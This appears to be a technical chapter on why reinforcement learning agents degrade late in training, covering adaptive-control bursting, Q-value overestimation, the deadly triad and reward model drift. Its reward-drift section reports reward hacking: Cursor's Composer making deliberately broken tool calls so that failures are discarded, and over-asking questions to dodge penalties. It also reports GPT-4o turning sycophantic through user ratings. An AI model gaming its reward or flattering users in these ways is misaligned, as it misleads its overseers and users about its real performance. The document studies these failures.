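Control engineers encountered a similar problem decades ago. An adaptive controller estimates a machine's properties while running it, and uses the estimates to choose the machine's inputs. If it controls the machine well, the machine hardly moves, so its behaviour provides little information about its properties. In *Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena* (1985), Brian Anderson analysed how the estimates can then drift until the system suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides new information, the estimates improve, and the system settles until the next burst.

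A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the output of a system follows

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + u_t + d,$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's input, $a$ is an unknown constant, and $d$ is a small constant disturbance that the controller does not know about. The controller tries to keep the output at zero by choosing $u_t = -\hat a_t y_t$, where $\hat a_t$ is its estimate of $a$. According to its own model, the next output will always be zero, so its prediction error is simply $y_{t+1}$. It corrects the estimate with

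$$\hat a_{t+1} = \hat a_t + g\,y_t\,y_{t+1},$$

where $g$ sets the speed of learning.

Suppose the estimate starts out exactly right, with $d = 0.1$ and $g = 0.01$. The disturbance holds the output near 0.1, so the product $y_t\,y_{t+1}$ is positive and the estimate slowly rises above the true value. As it rises, the output shrinks from 0.10 towards 0.05, so control seems to improve. After about 23,000 steps, the estimate is too high by 1 and the system becomes unstable. Any small deviation now changes sign and grows at every step. The growing swings make the product strongly negative, which pulls the estimate back down and ends the burst, and the drift begins again.

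Engineers can prevent this by adding a small random test signal to the input, which keeps the data informative. In the example, a signal with a standard deviation of 0.1 would stop the average drift when the estimate is 0.41 too high, well within the stable range. The output would then fluctuate by about 0.11, which worsens everyday performance. Three other remedies need no test signal: a dead zone switches learning off while errors are small, leakage constantly pulls the estimates back towards trusted values, and projection keeps them within fixed limits.

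In reinforcement learning, exploration serves as the test signal. A PPO agent whose $\sigma$ shrinks gets less information about what would happen if it behaved differently. The comparison shows how an adaptive system can seem to keep improving while it drifts towards failure, but it does not prove that the same process occurs in neural networks. Like the racing agents, the adaptive controller recovers after each burst, so the comparison also suggests repeated lapses more than one lasting collapse.

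### A test against the physical cart-pole

The late decline of the physical cart-pole agents is hard to attribute to forgotten failures, because every round of training used all the episodes so far. Even if only the first 100 episodes had failed, failures would still have made up a fifth of the stored episodes at the end.

Primacy bias is an unlikely explanation, even though the fresh network learned good control from the same data. The old networks had controlled the pole well for about 100 episodes, which they could hardly have done if early training had severely impaired them. The order of the data also can't explain why two of the three fresh networks trained on the first 134 episodes got worse, since they received all those episodes at once. But they did train repeatedly on bootstrapped targets, and such training can fail even when the data are good.

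## Value overestimation

Bootstrapped targets become riskier when an algorithm picks the highest of its own estimates. Some estimates are too high by chance, and the highest is likely to be one of them. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, makes this choice in every update. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and trains the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

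where $s'$ is the next state. The resulting overestimation can change which action looks best, so it can push a good policy towards worse behaviour.

### How small errors add up

Suppose ten actions in a state have the same true value, and each estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten exceeds the true value by 1.54 on average, an effect called maximization bias.

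The maximum can be too high even when the errors aren't independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if the ten errors sum to zero and their average square is 1, the maximum is too high by at least 1/3. The errors can come from any source, including random outcomes or a network that fits the sampled states perfectly but is inaccurate between them.

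Bootstrapping then passes the bias back to earlier states. If every state has ten equal actions and fresh errors of the same size, the bias after one more step is

$$b_{n+1} = \gamma\,(b_n + 1.54).$$

| Steps of bootstrapping | Bias at a discount of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 97 |
| 500 | 151 |
| no limit | 152 |

If no reward exceeds 1, the highest possible return at a discount of 0.99 is 100, so the bias alone would be larger than any real return. The accumulated bias is the bias per step multiplied by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at a discount of 0.99 and 49 at 0.98. At a discount of 1, the accumulated bias has no limit. Lange and colleagues used 0.98 for their cart-pole and warn that a discount of 1, the original choice for their method, can make the estimates diverge without extra precautions.

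SAC and TD3 choose from a continuous range of actions. They train the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly, which has a similar effect to computing a maximum over a list of actions. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that these greedy policy updates amplify errors from early in training.

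### Acting on an error exposes it

Real agents usually stay far below 152. When one action is clearly better than the others, the maximum nearly always selects it, and most of the bias disappears. Errors in neighbouring states also come from the same network, so they are not independent from one step to the next.

When an agent overestimates an action's value, it takes that action, gets less than it expected, and trains on the result, which can correct the estimate. Overestimation is harmless when it raises all values equally, because the ranking of the actions stays the same. DQN plays Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns.

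This correction can weaken on a plateau. Suppose an agent with ten actions picks one at random 1% of the time and otherwise takes the one it rates highest. It then tries each of the other actions about once in 1,000 visits to a state. Between those tries, updates for other states keep changing the estimates for these actions. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how such changes alter the policy, which in turn changes the value targets, so that value changes and policy changes amplify each other.

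When an action's estimated value drifts too high, the agent tries that action as a result, and the outcome helps correct the estimate. Schaul and colleagues suggest that frequent changes in the preferred action may be a useful form of exploration. This correction rarely stops altogether, but overestimation is most dangerous when a single trial can do a lot of damage or when feedback arrives late.

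An agent near its best performance also has little to gain from changing its policy. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, derive a bound that shows why this matters:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\hat A - \varepsilon\right).$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\hat A$ is the average advantage the critic predicts for the new policy $\pi'$, and $\varepsilon$ is the critic's average error in the situations $\pi'$ will visit. Early in training, $\hat A$ can be much larger than $\varepsilon$. On a plateau, most of a predicted gain may be error, so the bound no longer guarantees that a change is safe.

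### From one inflated value to recovery or divergence

Suppose the usual action in some state is worth 10 and a rarely tried alternative is worth 6. Updates for other states happen to raise the alternative's estimate to 11. The agent switches to the alternative, and if the step from the preceding state to this one gives no reward, the preceding state's target rises from 9.9 to 10.9.

If the alternative leads quickly to a real reward, the agent soon learns that the alternative is worth only 6 and switches back, so performance dips only briefly. But if the states that follow are overvalued too, their estimates keep the alternative's estimated value near 11. The error then lasts until updates from real rewards have spread back through those states, and the agent may behave badly in the meantime.

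The estimates diverge if raising an estimate raises its own target by even more. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate this with a standard example that has two states and no rewards. A single weight $w$ determines both values: the first state's value is $w$ and the second's is $2w$. Both should be zero. If training updates only the first state, whose target is $2\gamma w$, each update changes the weight by

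$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w.$$

With a discount of 0.99 and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, the weight grows by 9.8% per update. Starting from 1, it passes a million after 148 updates.

Training on the second state as often as the agent visits it would bring the weight back to zero. The failure therefore requires three conditions, which researchers call the deadly triad: bootstrapping, a function that shares weights between states, and off-policy training. Off-policy training uses data that don't match the behaviour of the policy being evaluated, such as old data from a replay buffer.

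The triad makes divergence possible but not inevitable. If the example has one more adjustable weight, the values first grow and then return to zero. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, attribute the difference to whether an update is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of value estimates. They used this analysis to build a stable deep Q-learning method without a target network or multiple critics.

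### Paired critics and target networks

Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose an action and a second set to evaluate it. In the ten-action example, the algorithm still tends to choose an action whose estimate in the first set is too high, but the second set's error for that action averages zero, so the bias disappears. When the actions differ in value, the algorithm sometimes chooses an inferior one. The second set correctly gives that action a lower value, so the estimate of the best available return is slightly too low.

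DQN already keeps a target network, an older copy of its network that supplies the values in the targets. With the copy held fixed, raising an estimate can't immediately raise its target. In the two-state example, a target network slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it. Double DQN also uses the copy as its second set of estimates:

$$r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{old}}\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s', a')\right).$$

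The two networks are closely related, so they share some errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore trains two separate value functions. This reduces overestimation further, but less overestimation does not always improve performance.

SAC and TD3 usually train two critics and build the target from the lower of their two estimates, which can make values too low. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lower one averages −0.56. With a discount factor of 0.99, bootstrapping would compound this to about −56 if actions were chosen without regard to the errors. In practice, the policy tends to choose actions that the critics overrate, which counteracts the underestimation, and the net bias can be positive or negative.

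Underestimation is harder for the agent to discover because it avoids actions it underrates and so never learns how good they are. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the minimum over several critics, while *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) adds a setting to adjust the bias, which varies in size with the problem. In a simple model, *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) finds that the values can settle at several different approximate solutions, even when the agent uses double Q-learning or the lower of two critics.

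### How often values diverge, and what it costs

In a 2018 study, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings per game and three runs of each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so any value estimate above 100 or below −100 had to be wrong. They call such estimates soft divergence.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" (van Hasselt et al., 2018), value estimates exceeded the largest possible return in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning and about 10% with double Q-learning. The rate was 33% for a variant that chose actions with the target network but evaluated them with the network being trained. This suggests that reducing maximization bias and using a target network to evaluate actions both help prevent overestimation.

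Value estimates did not grow without limit in any run. They often passed a million early in training, but typically fell back below 100. Bootstrapping less also reduced soft divergence. With plain Q-learning, it fell from 94% to 21% of runs when targets included ten real rewards instead of one. Prioritized replay raised the rate of soft divergence from 52% to 77%, and from 2% to 23% with double Q-learning.

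Settings with unrealistic value estimates tended to score worse. But some agents played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because they still ranked their actions about right. The runs lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length for DQN, so they give little evidence of what happens after a long plateau.

The 2015 experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues, which ran for 200 million frames, provide better evidence of a fall in scores. DQN overestimated its returns in all 49 games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its estimates became extremely high, and scores dropped when the overestimation began. Double DQN, which mainly changes how the target evaluates actions, was much more stable, so maximization bias probably contributed to the drops. The study doesn't establish how long scores had been level before they dropped.

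The usual summary scores don't show such drops because they come from the best policy found at any point in training. Even by that measure, Double DQN outscored DQN on Asterix, 15,150 to 6,012.

### Heavy early training revisited

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues offer a different explanation for the failures that Nikishin and colleagues attributed to primacy bias. They repeated the heavy early training on another task, in which a simulated finger spins an object, with up to 100,000 updates on 1,000 transitions.

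Value estimates grew enormously during the heavy training, even for transitions in the data. Overfitting alone would not explain this, because a critic that had only overfitted would have predicted those transitions' values well. More updates led to larger value estimates and lower returns afterwards, but many agents eventually learned.

The value estimates probably began to grow because of actions missing from the data. When Hussing and colleagues kept the policy close to the stored actions, the estimates grew much less. Adam then seems to have amplified the errors. The growth almost disappeared with plain gradient descent and momentum, but worsened with RMSProp, which, like Adam, scales updates using a running average of squared gradients. *AdamO* (2026) modifies Adam to suppress value collapse in agents that learn only from stored data.

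To stop the growth, Hussing and colleagues rescaled the critic's last hidden layer to length 1:

$$Q(s,a) = w^\top \frac{\phi(s,a)}{\lVert \phi(s,a) \rVert}.$$

The estimate then cannot exceed the length of the output weights $w$, however large the features $\phi$ become. With this change, the values stayed realistic and the agent began learning as soon as normal training resumed. The original agents already had paired critics, which were not enough on their own.

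The normalized critic also worked in ordinary training. Across 15 simulated tasks, agents that used it with eight updates per step did about as well on average as agents with regular resets and 32 updates per step. Resetting the policy network still helped at 32 updates per step, so value divergence was not the only problem. On a hopping task, agents with normalized critics did better with one critic than with two, which suggests that pessimism had been hurting their performance.

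Value divergence could start a late collapse and also damage the network enough to make it last. In five runs of a humanoid task with 32 updates per step, values diverged at arbitrary times, not only near the start. In an experiment with heavy early training, some critics' estimates fell from very high to very low and their feature rank dropped. Some of these agents recovered as new data came in, while others remained stuck. However, the agents in the heavy-training experiment had no skill to lose, and the humanoid results do not show that performance had reached a plateau before the values diverged.

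### Larger and normalized critics

Larger critics can be less stable. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, studied 612 runs of SAC and TD3, mostly with 2,048 units per layer and no normalization. They stopped a run if the critic's error or average estimate grew extremely large. At four updates per step on Walker2d, a simulated walking task, they stopped 31 of 64 SAC runs within 80,000 steps. At 16 updates per step, all ten runs with large networks diverged within 30,000 steps, while none of the 24 runs with the standard 256 units per layer diverged within 40,000. The smaller networks also used smaller batches, so network size may not explain the whole difference.

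None of the 32 Walker2d runs with layer normalization diverged, while 17 of the 32 matching runs without it did. But normalization slowed learning or limited the returns the agents reached. In the 15 pairs where neither run diverged, the median final return was 85 with normalization and 252 without.

Rising values rarely cost the Walker2d agents much within this period. Only one of the original 64 runs fell below half its best return when averaged over 10,000 steps. That count could miss later harm, because Bu and colleagues stopped the runs whose critics diverged. Four runs on HalfCheetah continued to 200,000 steps, with 16 updates per step:

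| Highest average value estimate | Best return | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| 245 | 1,460 | 1,460 |
| 266 | 2,321 | 2,321 |
| 306 | 885 | 806 |
| 6,240 | 932 | −355 |

Only the agent with runaway value estimates lost its skill. A return of 932 over a 1,000-step episode corresponds to a discounted return of roughly 93 at a discount of 0.99, so its critic's estimates were far too high. The overestimation account predicts this pattern, but this is a single run, and the critic's error could have grown because the policy was already failing.

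Value estimates can also come back down. Four runs on Ant continued to 200,000 steps without triggering the stopping rule. Their average estimates reached peaks of 8,000 to 70,000, then fell more than tenfold, although three were rising again by the end. None of the Ant agents had earned a positive return in the first 80,000 steps, so these runs can't show whether agents would regain a lost skill once their value estimates became realistic.

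### Could it explain the cart-pole's decline?

This mechanism may have affected the physical cart-pole agents, because their targets always used the lowest estimated cost and they had no second critic. When the pole is nearly balanced, a single brief action may make little difference to the total cost, so small errors in the estimates could determine which action looks best.

Overestimation could also explain why two of the three fresh networks trained on a fixed dataset got worse, since they received no new data to show that an action was worse than they had estimated.

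The network's output layer kept the estimates between 0 and 1, so they could not have grown into the millions. If overestimation caused the collapse, it did so by changing the ranking of actions within that range. Comparing predicted with actual costs before and after episode 200 would test this explanation.

### Why PPO mostly escapes

PPO's critic estimates the value of the current policy. Its targets contain no maximum over actions, so they include errors in both directions without a built-in bias towards overestimates. PPO also trains on fresh data, so it updates states roughly as often as the current policy visits them, which removes the off-policy part of the deadly triad. An action that looked good by chance becomes more likely, but the agent then tries it more often and measures the result. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that the deadly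 triad is a reason to prefer on-policy training, but that such training can still become unstable.

Maximization bias can't explain every collapse. When PPO failed on Phoenix, its critic's features were still rich, and the damage was in the policy network. The auction bidder's critic was inaccurate, but it underestimated future reward.

PPO's critic can still overestimate values in states the agent rarely visits. Sandhu and Parr found this in Four Rooms, a small maze where PPO's performance collapsed around iteration 80. The critic overestimated the value of the bottom room and the squares along the left wall, and the policy got worse there. The agent then learned to avoid those areas, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the critic. Overestimation can have this effect even without a maximum over actions, because a good action can get a negative advantage if the critic's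 value for the state is too high.

Sandhu and Parr prevented the collapse by separating the policy that collects data from the one the critic evaluates. They held the evaluated policy fixed until the value estimates settled, while the data-collecting policy continued to change and explore. The agent kept visiting the valuable parts of the maze and reached the optimal policy. This supports their explanation, but the method changes both the data and the critic's targets, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more.

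## Reward model drift

The collapses of the simulated ant, the cart-pole agents and the Atari players showed up as falling scores. But when the reward is only an estimate of what the developers want, an agent can get much worse while its training reward holds steady or keeps rising. No program can check exactly whether an essay is good or medical advice is helpful, so developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it.

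Reward model drift is a growing gap between the training reward and the real quality of the policy's outputs. If the reward model is fixed, the policy can move towards outputs that the reward model misjudges. If developers retrain the reward model on the policy's own outputs, its errors can change as the policy changes. If the reward comes from live users, the meaning of their feedback can change, or the company can collect it in a way that leaves out failures.

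### The rise and fall of true quality

Human judgements are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to predict its choices. They then used PPO to train a language model on the score from one of the smaller models, and checked the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

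The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting version, the gain in true quality followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where the logarithm is natural. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed.

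The curve peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = e^{1.5}$, a KL divergence of about 20. The gain falls to zero at $d = e^{2.5}$, a divergence of about 148, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training.

| KL divergence from the start | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.8 |
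| 36 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 148 | 0.0 |
| 200 | −0.8 |

The broad top of this curve would look like a plateau. In these experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If quality peaked at step 1,000, it would stay within 5% of its best from about step 700 to step 1,330 and lose the whole gain by about step 2,700. The formula therefore allows quality to fall after a high plateau, but only gradually.

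A divergence of 20 is not a general safety limit. When Gao and colleagues picked the best of many answers instead of using PPO, quality peaked at a much smaller divergence. The peak came at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, but Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes. They also warn that the pattern may break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

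### Why errors cause a fall and not just a smaller gain

An imperfect reward model does not necessarily make the policy worse. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of quality on average, so training raises true quality more slowly than the score but never lowers it. Adding the same constant to every score is also harmless, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, because the ranking of the outputs stays the same.

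Quality can fall only if the relationship between score and quality changes as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length. The policy then produces longer and longer answers, well past the point where the extra length helps.

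More data makes the reward model reliable over a wider range, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simplified case in which the qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

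where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 5, and a million support only about 10.

Beyond that point the bound is flat, so on its own it implies that improvement stops, not that it reverses. The law closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences. But those experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not include a long run of reinforcement learning.

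This problem can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula from Gao and colleagues also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference data.

### Evidence from newer systems

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems for about 195 steps, using the score of a fixed reward model as the reward. The reward model compared each solution with a reference answer and judged 89% of solutions correctly on a separate benchmark. Around step 120, the policy's accuracy on 500 test problems dropped from 58% to below 52%, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1.0, the maximum. Its final reported accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 54.6% before training.

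The reward model's benchmark accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of how it would score the answers the policy learned to write. The drop was also much more abrupt than the formula would predict, possibly because the policy found a trick that worked on almost every problem and then used it everywhere.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a slower decline when a language model did the judging. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the answer met. Some criteria were as general as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy by opening every answer with a neat summary, whatever the content. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the policy on questions outside the training set.

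On science questions, the stronger judge's score for a model with 8 billion parameters peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. On medical questions, it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Consistent over-strictness in the stronger judge would have lowered its scores throughout training but would not have made them decline. However, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the policy did.

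*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task where an exact program could score every answer, so the true reward is certain. When the policy trained on a flawed checker, its training reward reached 0.940 on held-out problems, while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 in 150 steps. A checker with a different flaw gave a similar result, with a training reward of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692, as the average number of citations per answer rose from 6.1 to 7.4. The losses in true reward were modest.

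The same method can fail with one reward and not with another. *MEND* (2026) trained an image generator for 200 updates on each of two learned rewards. When the reward predicted which images people would pick, other measures of quality improved and then levelled off. When it predicted how attractive an image looks, the reward score rose from 5.2 to 9.7 while every other measure collapsed.

Some of these failures come early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its reward rose and its answers sounded more like a lawyer's. Together, these runs are strong evidence that a policy can get worse while its reward rises, but weaker evidence that a long plateau comes first, since most of them lasted only a few hundred steps.

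Making the reward less predictable helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always raise the reward. In the science test, quality still fell, but by 18.0 and 16.4 points respectively instead of 21.5. The best score barely changed.

### Updating the reward model during training

A reward model that fails on outputs unlike its training data can be retrained with new judgements of the policy's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, true quality should be higher by $\beta d \log k$ than with a single reward model. With the constants above, four stages would give a gain of about 6.8 at a divergence of 148, where a single reward model gives none. The prediction assumes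 that each stage starts again from the beginning of the same curve.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the approach over four rounds, again with a larger reward model in place of people. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. In the first round, true quality fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gains shrank after three rounds, however, and some over-optimization remained in every variant they tried.

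The best variant pooled the preferences from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version each time. Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They over-optimized again in the second round, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, while restarted policies kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the low entropy left by prolonged training. A bad reward can therefore cause a drop in performance that persists even after developers improve the reward.

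Hong and colleagues updated their reward model at every step. A rule-based program picked out a correct solution, a language model rewrote it to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learned to score the original above the rewrite. The program missed many correct solutions, but 96% of those it accepted were correct, so its examples were reliable. The training reward stayed around 0.5, and the policy did not collapse, finishing at 58.05% on the 500 test problems.

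This is good evidence that updates can stop a policy from exploiting a reward model, but the method depends on a program that checks whether answers are correct, and no such program exists for essays or advice. Training on the program's output alone reached 57.55%, so the reward model added little.

Updating the reward model can also make its errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a loop in which the policy exploits a reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces them. Accurate labels should correct the score of an overrated output, but a reward model too small to represent true quality everywhere may fix one error only by creating another. The policy also determines which outputs enter the training data, so errors on other outputs can go uncorrected.

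In one simulation, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space where the true quality of every point was known. The reward model trained on a buffer of only 50 examples. The policy first moved towards the best point, then drifted away as it over-optimized the flawed reward. Giving the reward model more capacity could improve the outcome substantially.

Their remedy makes the policy take account of how its outputs will change the reward model. In its practical form, it adds a correction based on the reward model's latest update:

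$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) - r_{\text{old}}(x,y).$$

$r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the scores for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before and after the update. A drop in score suggests that the reward model had overrated the answer and may still overrate it, so the method lowers the score further.

Gauthier and colleagues trained a small language model using a related correction for pairs of answers. The model won 54.6% of its comparisons with one trained by the standard method, excluding 374 ties out of 817 comparisons. A version with access to the true preferences won 63.2%. They compared only the final models, so the results don't show whether the correction prevents late collapse.

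A reward model that trains only on the newest outputs can also forget old failures, much as the racing agents did. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this by adding stored outputs from earlier policies to the reward model's training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead reweights the training data to match the current policy's outputs and retrains the reward model in stages. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a more cautious scheme that includes a fixed set of reference data in every update, rejects updates that drift too far from it, and changes the policy more slowly than the reward model.

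Retraining a model on data it has influenced does not always amplify its errors. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows mathematically that repeated retraining can settle on patterns that don't depend on the model, even when those patterns are weak compared with the model's own influence. The analysis covers models that predict outcomes, not policies that search for high scores, so it offers limited reassurance here.

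### Composer and the feedback of its users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on its customers' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from people using the current version and turns their responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights and runs tests, including its own coding benchmark. If the tests show no significant decline, the new version replaces the old one, so customers can get several versions in a day.

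Because of this speed, nearly all the training data comes from the current policy. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They also prefer real customers to simulated ones because people are much harder to simulate than the computers they use.

In tests that gave different versions to different groups of users, the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Service improved, but training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards.

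The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures never counted against it.

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time. An attempt with valid calls then earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded one earns 0, which creates an incentive for broken calls. But discarded examples produce no updates, so training never rewarded the broken calls directly. More likely, each failed attempt with valid calls made such calls less probable on those tasks, which made broken calls more probable.

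The company fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they found the problem.

The other behaviour was harder to recognize because it often looked sensible. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many. Without a change, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. The team noticed the decline while monitoring that rate and changed the reward to stabilize it.

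Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide with real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real customers want working code, so if the reward captures what they want, a higher reward means a better model. Each attempt to cheat then shows developers a problem to fix.

The argument depends on that "if", and the condition failed in both cases. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed customers, but Cursor discarded those examples before they could affect the reward. Cursor discovered the falling edit rate through its own monitoring. Real users can provide better evidence than a simulation, but someone still has to collect that evidence and look beyond the reward.

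Composer, a product in continuous training, developed the kind of behaviour that could lead to a late-onset collapse, although the published results don't show one. The risk may change as tasks get longer. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between responses. These agents would receive fewer judgements, though each would cover a complete piece of work.

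### When users reward the wrong thing

Users sometimes approve of a change that makes a model worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

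Most of the checks before release looked good, including a trial in which a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It released the model over April 24 and 25, 2025. By April 27 the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on April 28 and finished about 24 hours later.

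OpenAI finished training this version of GPT-4o before releasing it, so its sycophancy is not a case of late-onset collapse. It does weaken the argument that real users will expose a bad reward, because their approval was part of the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

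An agent that learns continuously from ratings could face the same problem with no release date to prompt a review. The meaning of a rating may also shift if users come to expect flattery. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) is a theoretical study of this kind of loop, in which a model's outputs change what people prefer, and their new preferences then determine which outputs the model trains on.

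### Why slower learning only delays the fall

In reward model drift, the optimizer works, but worse behaviour earns a higher measured reward, so the updates that would normally correct the policy make it worse. This can explain both why performance collapses and why it doesn't recover. In the other mechanisms, the agent fails to earn reward because its network no longer learns well, its steps are too large, or its value estimates are wrong. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward model drift from faults in the training objective itself, where the reward can be right but individual tokens get the wrong weight.

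A lower learning rate delays the peak in true quality but does not prevent the decline after it. If it halves the distance $d$ covered per step, a peak at step 1,000 moves to about step 2,000. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues penalized the policy for moving away from its starting version, true quality at a given divergence was no better than without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence on the same curve, much like stopping the run early.

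Resetting the network has the same limitation. A fresh policy can learn well again, but it is likely to find the same errors if the reward is unchanged. The restarts in Wolf and colleagues' experiment helped because each came with a new reward model trained on more data.

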